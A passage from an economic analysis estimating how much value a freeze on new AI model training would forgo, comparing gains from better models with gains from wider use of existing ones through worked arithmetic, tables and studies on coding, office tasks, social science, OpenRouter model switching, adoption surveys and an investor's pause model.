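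Both results concern how much code people write. Neither shows whether a better model makes that code quicker to check, which is what matters for clearing the bottleneck. A large firm could find out by giving a new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks early and keeping reviewers and approval rules the same for everyone. If the early teams' changes needed fewer revisions and less review time, with no rise in defects over the following months, the old model's errors had caused at least part of the delay. The firm could then leave other teams on the old model and give them more reviewers or better automated tests. Any extra software those teams finished would have been part of the old model's backlog.

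## How much value comes from newer models and how much from wider use of old ones

The value lost by halting training is the difference between two scenarios for the next one to three years. In the first, developers freeze today's models, while people keep learning to use them and companies keep building tools around them. In the second, people and companies do the same, but developers also release new models. The gain in the first scenario is the part of the backlog that people would put to use in that time.

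Total value is the number of uses, N, times the average value per use, v. If uses grow by ΔN and the value per use grows by Δv, total value grows by

v × ΔN + N × Δv + ΔN × Δv.

Here v × ΔN is the gain from wider use at the old value per use, N × Δv is the gain from better results in existing uses, and the interaction, ΔN × Δv, is the gain from better results in new uses. Suppose uses rise from 100 to 160 while better models raise the value per use from 10 to 18. Total value rises from 1,000 to 2,880. Of the 1,880 gain, 600 comes from wider use, 800 from better models and 480 from the interaction.

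A freeze would preserve the 600 only if all 60 new uses would have come without better models. If half of them came only because the models improved, a freeze leaves 30 new uses worth 10 each, a gain of 300. The split can also understate the old models' contribution, since practice and better tools make each use more valuable too. The table shows the gain under a freeze, and its share of the 1,880, if practice and tools alone would have raised the value per use to 13.

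| New uses that would have come anyway | Gain if value per use stays at 10 | Gain if value per use rises to 13 |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 600 (32%) | 1,080 (57%) |
| 30 | 300 (16%) | 690 (37%) |
| None | 0 | 300 (16%) |

The growth from 1,000 to 2,880 doesn't show what drives adoption, so it isn't enough to determine which of these cases is the real one.

AI companies' revenue doesn't separate the two sources of value either. Excluding Google's Gemini, it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Todd thinks revenue probably understates value, because competition from open-source models holds prices down. New customers, heavier use and better models all raise revenue, and all three were happening at once.

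### The same job with two models

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026), by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, describes a pilot experiment that kept the job the same and varied only the model. The pilot randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training). People with Fable 5 matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times.

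Both groups had a capable AI, so the difference between them measures what the newer model added to an existing use. The difference is large for two models that Anthropic released in the same half-year. An employer who needed exactly the result the Opus group reached would save 3.6 hours of someone's time.

An employer who wanted the best script possible in eight hours might gain much less than the 1.8-fold speedup suggests. If the improvement in the script grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, that speedup means people with Fable 5 had improved the script 35% more at any given moment. If the easy savings come early and the improvement grows only with the tenth root of the hours, the same speedup means they had improved it 6% more.

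The pilot covers one job, and METR publishes its notes with less review than its research papers. Newer models have improved most at this kind of work, where an agent can time a script and see at once whether a change has helped. A faster script is also worth little to a team that runs it only twice, so speed and value can differ, as they did in METR's survey of technical workers.

### Short office tasks

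Newer models made much less difference to short office tasks. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 language models or to none. Participants did tasks such as revising a financial report or evaluating vendors' contracts, which took about 26 minutes on average. Each year of model progress cut the time by about 8%, so people did roughly 9% more work per hour. Having any AI raised their base pay per minute by 81%. At those rates, an existing user would need about seven years of model progress to gain as much as a non-user gains by starting to use AI.

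Both numbers are less reliable than they look. Participants earned a fixed $15 for each acceptable task, so someone who finished in three minutes made $5 a minute and greatly raised the average earnings per minute. The average time was about 26 minutes for all participants and about 25 for those without AI, which suggests that much of the 81% comes from a minority of very fast workers. For the 8%, the analysis treats people without AI as if they were using a model from November 2022, the month ChatGPT launched. Some of the apparent progress between models may therefore be the difference between having AI and having none.

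Both of those problems make AI look more useful than it was, and the second makes newer models in particular look better. But the set-up also put newer models at a disadvantage, because participants had a text-only chatbot with few tools, and tool use is one of the areas where models have improved most. The yearly cut in time was 10.7% on purely analytical tasks, but 4.8%, too small to distinguish from zero, on tasks that required several programs or steps outside the chat.

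Merali's results on quality are better evidence for a backlog than any results on speed. Experts graded the analytical work on a scale up to 7. People without AI averaged 3.52, and people with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had. The strongest models working alone averaged more than 6. A grade of 5 or above doubled a participant's pay, so anyone who turned a 6 into a 4 gave up $15. Merali concludes that people could improve a weak model's draft but lowered the quality of a strong model's draft towards their own level.

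They may instead have asked for less than Merali did when he had the models work alone, and so started from worse drafts. Under either explanation, people could learn the missing skill with the models they already have. The skill is risky because someone who learns to leave drafts alone will also leave bad ones alone. This is the case in the earlier arithmetic where the value per use rises to 13 without a new model.

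Merali goes on to estimate the effect on American productivity over a decade. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9%) by the average gain on those tasks and by labour's share of their cost (57%). If models keep improving at 8% a year, the result is about 20%. With the improvement set to zero, the same formula gives

0.199 × 0.813 × 0.57 ≈ 9.2%,

so on his figures existing models would supply nearly half of the gain. But the formula applies the full 81% to every task that AI can affect. It assumes the diffusion that OpenAI and its critics are arguing about.

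### Handing out an existing tool

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial of wider use. In March 2026 the researchers recruited social scientists who had not adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. Over six months, those 400 started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but did not submit or post more papers.

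Six months is a short time to start, finish and write up a study, so the papers may still come. So far, though, the gains have shrunk before reaching publication, just as they shrink at software companies between writing code and releasing it. The result is more credible because it comes from the company that sells Claude Code, which would surely have preferred to announce more papers.

Free access also changed people's habits less than one might expect. Of those who received it, 34% used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. For analysis the figures were 42% and 35%, and for checking whether results held up under other assumptions, 39% and 28%. For each task, most people with a free agent did not use AI. If lack of access were the main barrier to use, the differences would have been much larger.

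The trial probably understates what coding agents can do for social science, because the control group could also use AI and often did. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents doubled from 20% in March to 40% in October. Those who had chosen to adopt agents before the trial produced more research than those who hadn't, and an automated grader rated their work higher, but they may have been more productive researchers to begin with. Several better models came out between March and October, so the doubling doesn't show how much use would have grown with only the models available in March.

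### How customers move between models

Software developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace where they can send requests to hundreds of models, mostly move on from old models. One would expect them to stay if the old models were good enough for most purposes. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the ten most used models in December 2025 were all less than ten months old. Those ten had held 20% of the market in August. An earlier analysis of the same market by Fradkin (2025) found that use of a new model rises quickly and settles within weeks.

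Fast switching shows that customers prefer the newer model, but not by how much, because anyone who can switch easily has a reason to do so even if the new model is only slightly better at the same price. Prices are better evidence of the size of the benefit. The price of matching the best models of 2023 fell about a thousandfold, yet the average price that customers paid per token stayed roughly constant. Customers could have kept the old standard and paid almost nothing, but they chose to spend the money on better models, which suggests that they valued the improvement at something close to what they were paying. Some of that spending came from habit and trust in a familiar supplier, so not all of it reflects the value of the newer models.

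The same data also contain good evidence for the other side. Programmers use models close to the frontier, but people who want translation or role-play mostly use much weaker ones. When demand is ranked by model ability, even the 90th percentile is well below the best model available. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues infer that for many uses a frontier model's extra ability isn't worth its price.

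Cheaper models have since gained share. Park reports in Forkast that Chinese models made up at least 30% of companies' tokens on OpenRouter in every week from 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46% by the middle of the year, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Chinese open-source models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones, so even 46% of the tokens would amount to only about 8% to 25% of the spending. Cheap models can also be new. DeepSeek's V4 Flash is a recent product of the same competition to train better models, so a freeze that covered every developer would have stopped it too.

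The most useful data for estimating the losses from a freeze on new models show how a release affects the use of other models. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 came out, many customers switched to it from Sonnet 3.5, upgrading their existing uses. Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 also caught on quickly, but MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports that they took little use from other models. If their use was new, such releases raise the number of uses as well as the value of each, and a freeze would lose both. But the data come from OpenRouter, which is only one marketplace, and some of those customers may have previously bought another model directly. Others may have come for low prices or fast answers.

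Older models often kept some of their users after a better one appeared, although OpenRouter makes switching easy. This surprised the economists at MIT FutureTech. A company that has built an application around a model has to test the replacement before switching, and testing may cost more than the improvement is worth. The older model may also suit some jobs better. Neither these data nor the figures on tokens show what share of spending older models keep.

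### How much room there is for wider use

Most people still use AI at work rarely or never. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), Gallup found that 16% of American employees used it daily in the third quarter of 2026, while 53% used it at least a few times a year. If everyone in the larger group used it daily, the number of daily users would more than triple without anyone new adopting AI. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

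Any of these businesses can buy the same models, so availability does not explain the difference between industries. The difference may come from habit, skill and old software, as OpenAI's argument about power users implies, or from the work itself, since a roofing company has less text and code to hand over than a publisher does. Later users of a tool also tend to gain less from it than the first users, who had the most reason to try it. Tripling the number of daily users would therefore less than triple the value, unless the new users had held off only because nobody had shown them how to use the tool.

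Kapoor and Narayanan, with the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani, give the best general reason to expect that a large backlog of unused capability will be put to use slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If so, freezing models at their current capability would make little difference to adoption over the next few years. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This counts somewhat against the idea that a freeze would matter little, because if weak performance on open-ended work keeps firms from using AI for it, reorganising will not be enough.

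OpenAI's plans raise the same doubt. Its product head, Fidji Simo, set the company's goal for 2026 as closing the gap between what models can do and how people use them. Yet The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* points out that OpenAI was reportedly considering subscriptions of up to $20,000 a month, and that it would need much better agents to justify them. Those could come from better software around an unchanged model, but OpenAI has never relied on that alone.

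A freeze could even speed up adoption in some firms. Suppose a bank spends $60,000 to adapt a model to its records and test it, and then saves $5,000 a month. It recovers the money in a year. If the bank expects to redo the work for a better model every six months, it loses $30,000 each time and would do better to wait. If models were frozen, it could go ahead. This illustrates Mowshowitz's point that rapid progress is a reason to hold off. Even without a freeze, the bank could keep its first model for the full year if the supplier still offers it.

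Fixed costs of this kind also limit the backlog. At MIT FutureTech's workshop on the economics of AI, Danial Lashkari and colleagues argued that a firm may leave a task to people even when AI does it more cheaply each time, because the task comes up too rarely to repay the cost of setting up the AI. A better model helps here only if it needs less adapting to the task.

Falling prices would bring in some of those tasks, but a freeze on new models would remove one of the causes of falling prices. The OECD finds that the best performance a buyer can get at each price keeps improving, partly because of competition from new entrants. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers making language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47. During a freeze, companies that host the same open model could still undercut one another. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues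 estimate that when one host cuts its price for a model by 10%, its sales of that model rise by slightly more than 10% in the short run. Some of those sales come from rival hosts, so total use must rise by less.

### A model that takes the answer as an input

At least one investor, worried about their own shares, has tried to estimate the financial impact of an AI pause. In their model, an international agency tightly restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028, and spending on training falls by 90%. One setting, "training dependence", represents how much of AI's near-term economic value requires new frontier training runs rather than just wider use of existing models.

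| Training dependence | Immediate fall in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22.2% |
| 0.5 | 27.8% |
| 0.8 | 31.2% |

The investor assumed the three values rather than estimating them from data, so the model is not evidence that the true figure is 0.5 or any other value. Within this set of guesses, the assumption matters less than one might think. More than tripling the dependence on training adds nine percentage points to the fall. An assumption about how central AI is to economic growth has about as much effect. The fall is still 18.9% with both assumptions at their lowest values, and it is 35.9% with both at their highest.

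Share prices can also fall without an overall loss of welfare. Suppose a pause left several companies selling models of similar quality, and competition cut the price of a subscription from $20 a month to $2. Shareholders would lose $18 a month per customer, customers would gain the same amount, and nobody would use AI less. The S&P 500 would reflect the shareholders' loss but not the customers' gain, or any benefit from the extra time for safety work, which is the usual reason for proposing a pause.

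### When and where a freeze would cost most

The share of the gain that existing models could produce without new ones shrinks over longer periods, at least if better models keep adding value at a steady rate. Suppose adoption starts at 100 uses and closes half the remaining gap to a ceiling of 160 each year, with or without new models. Each use is worth 10 at the start, and new models raise that value by 20% a year.

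| Years from now | Gain with frozen models | Gain with new models | Share that frozen models supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 560 | 54% |
| 2 | 450 | 1,088 | 41% |
| 3 | 525 | 1,635 | 32% |

Gains from wider use of existing models slow as use nears its limit, while improvements from newer models compound. But if firms have to reorganise before they benefit, as the productivity J-curve implies, much of the gain from existing models will also arrive late.

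The answer also varies between fields. Translation customers already choose models far below the frontier, so a freeze on new models would have little effect on the quality they get. Programmers would lose more, because they buy the best models they can get, and coding agents spread as those models improved. Programmers have probably also used up more of their existing backlog than anyone else.

In *AI in Science*, a survey of more than 600 scientists by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), nearly half said they used some form of AI every day. They estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week, though people's estimates of their own time savings can be inaccurate. They also reported a growing number of untested hypotheses. A chemist who already has more ideas than laboratory time to test them gains little from a model that supplies ideas faster, whether the model is old or new.

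In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use of ChatGPT for science. There may be a lot of room to use the same model for designing experiments or analysing data, or scientists may have tried this and found the answers inadequate. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, to check, clarify or revise the output. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when a request called for more expertise. This is consistent with checking being a limit on the harder uses, though experts may also have more to ask.

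The date of the freeze may matter as much as the field. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects, the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to about 16% in July 2026. After a freeze in October 2025, clients could have delegated almost no projects from start to finish, except any that better software made possible. If the freeze had come in July 2026 instead, they could have delegated about one project in six, but they would still have had to find out which ones.

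A later freeze therefore leaves a larger backlog, partly because people have had the least time to learn the newest models. It may also prevent larger gains. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the pace Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, they will grow tenfold in a year. How much value that growth adds depends on whether it takes particular tasks past their reliability thresholds. Epoch AI's staff handed their simple charts over to AI only after Fable 5.1 came out in September. Had developers stopped in August, the staff might still be making those charts themselves, even with more training in how to use the older models.
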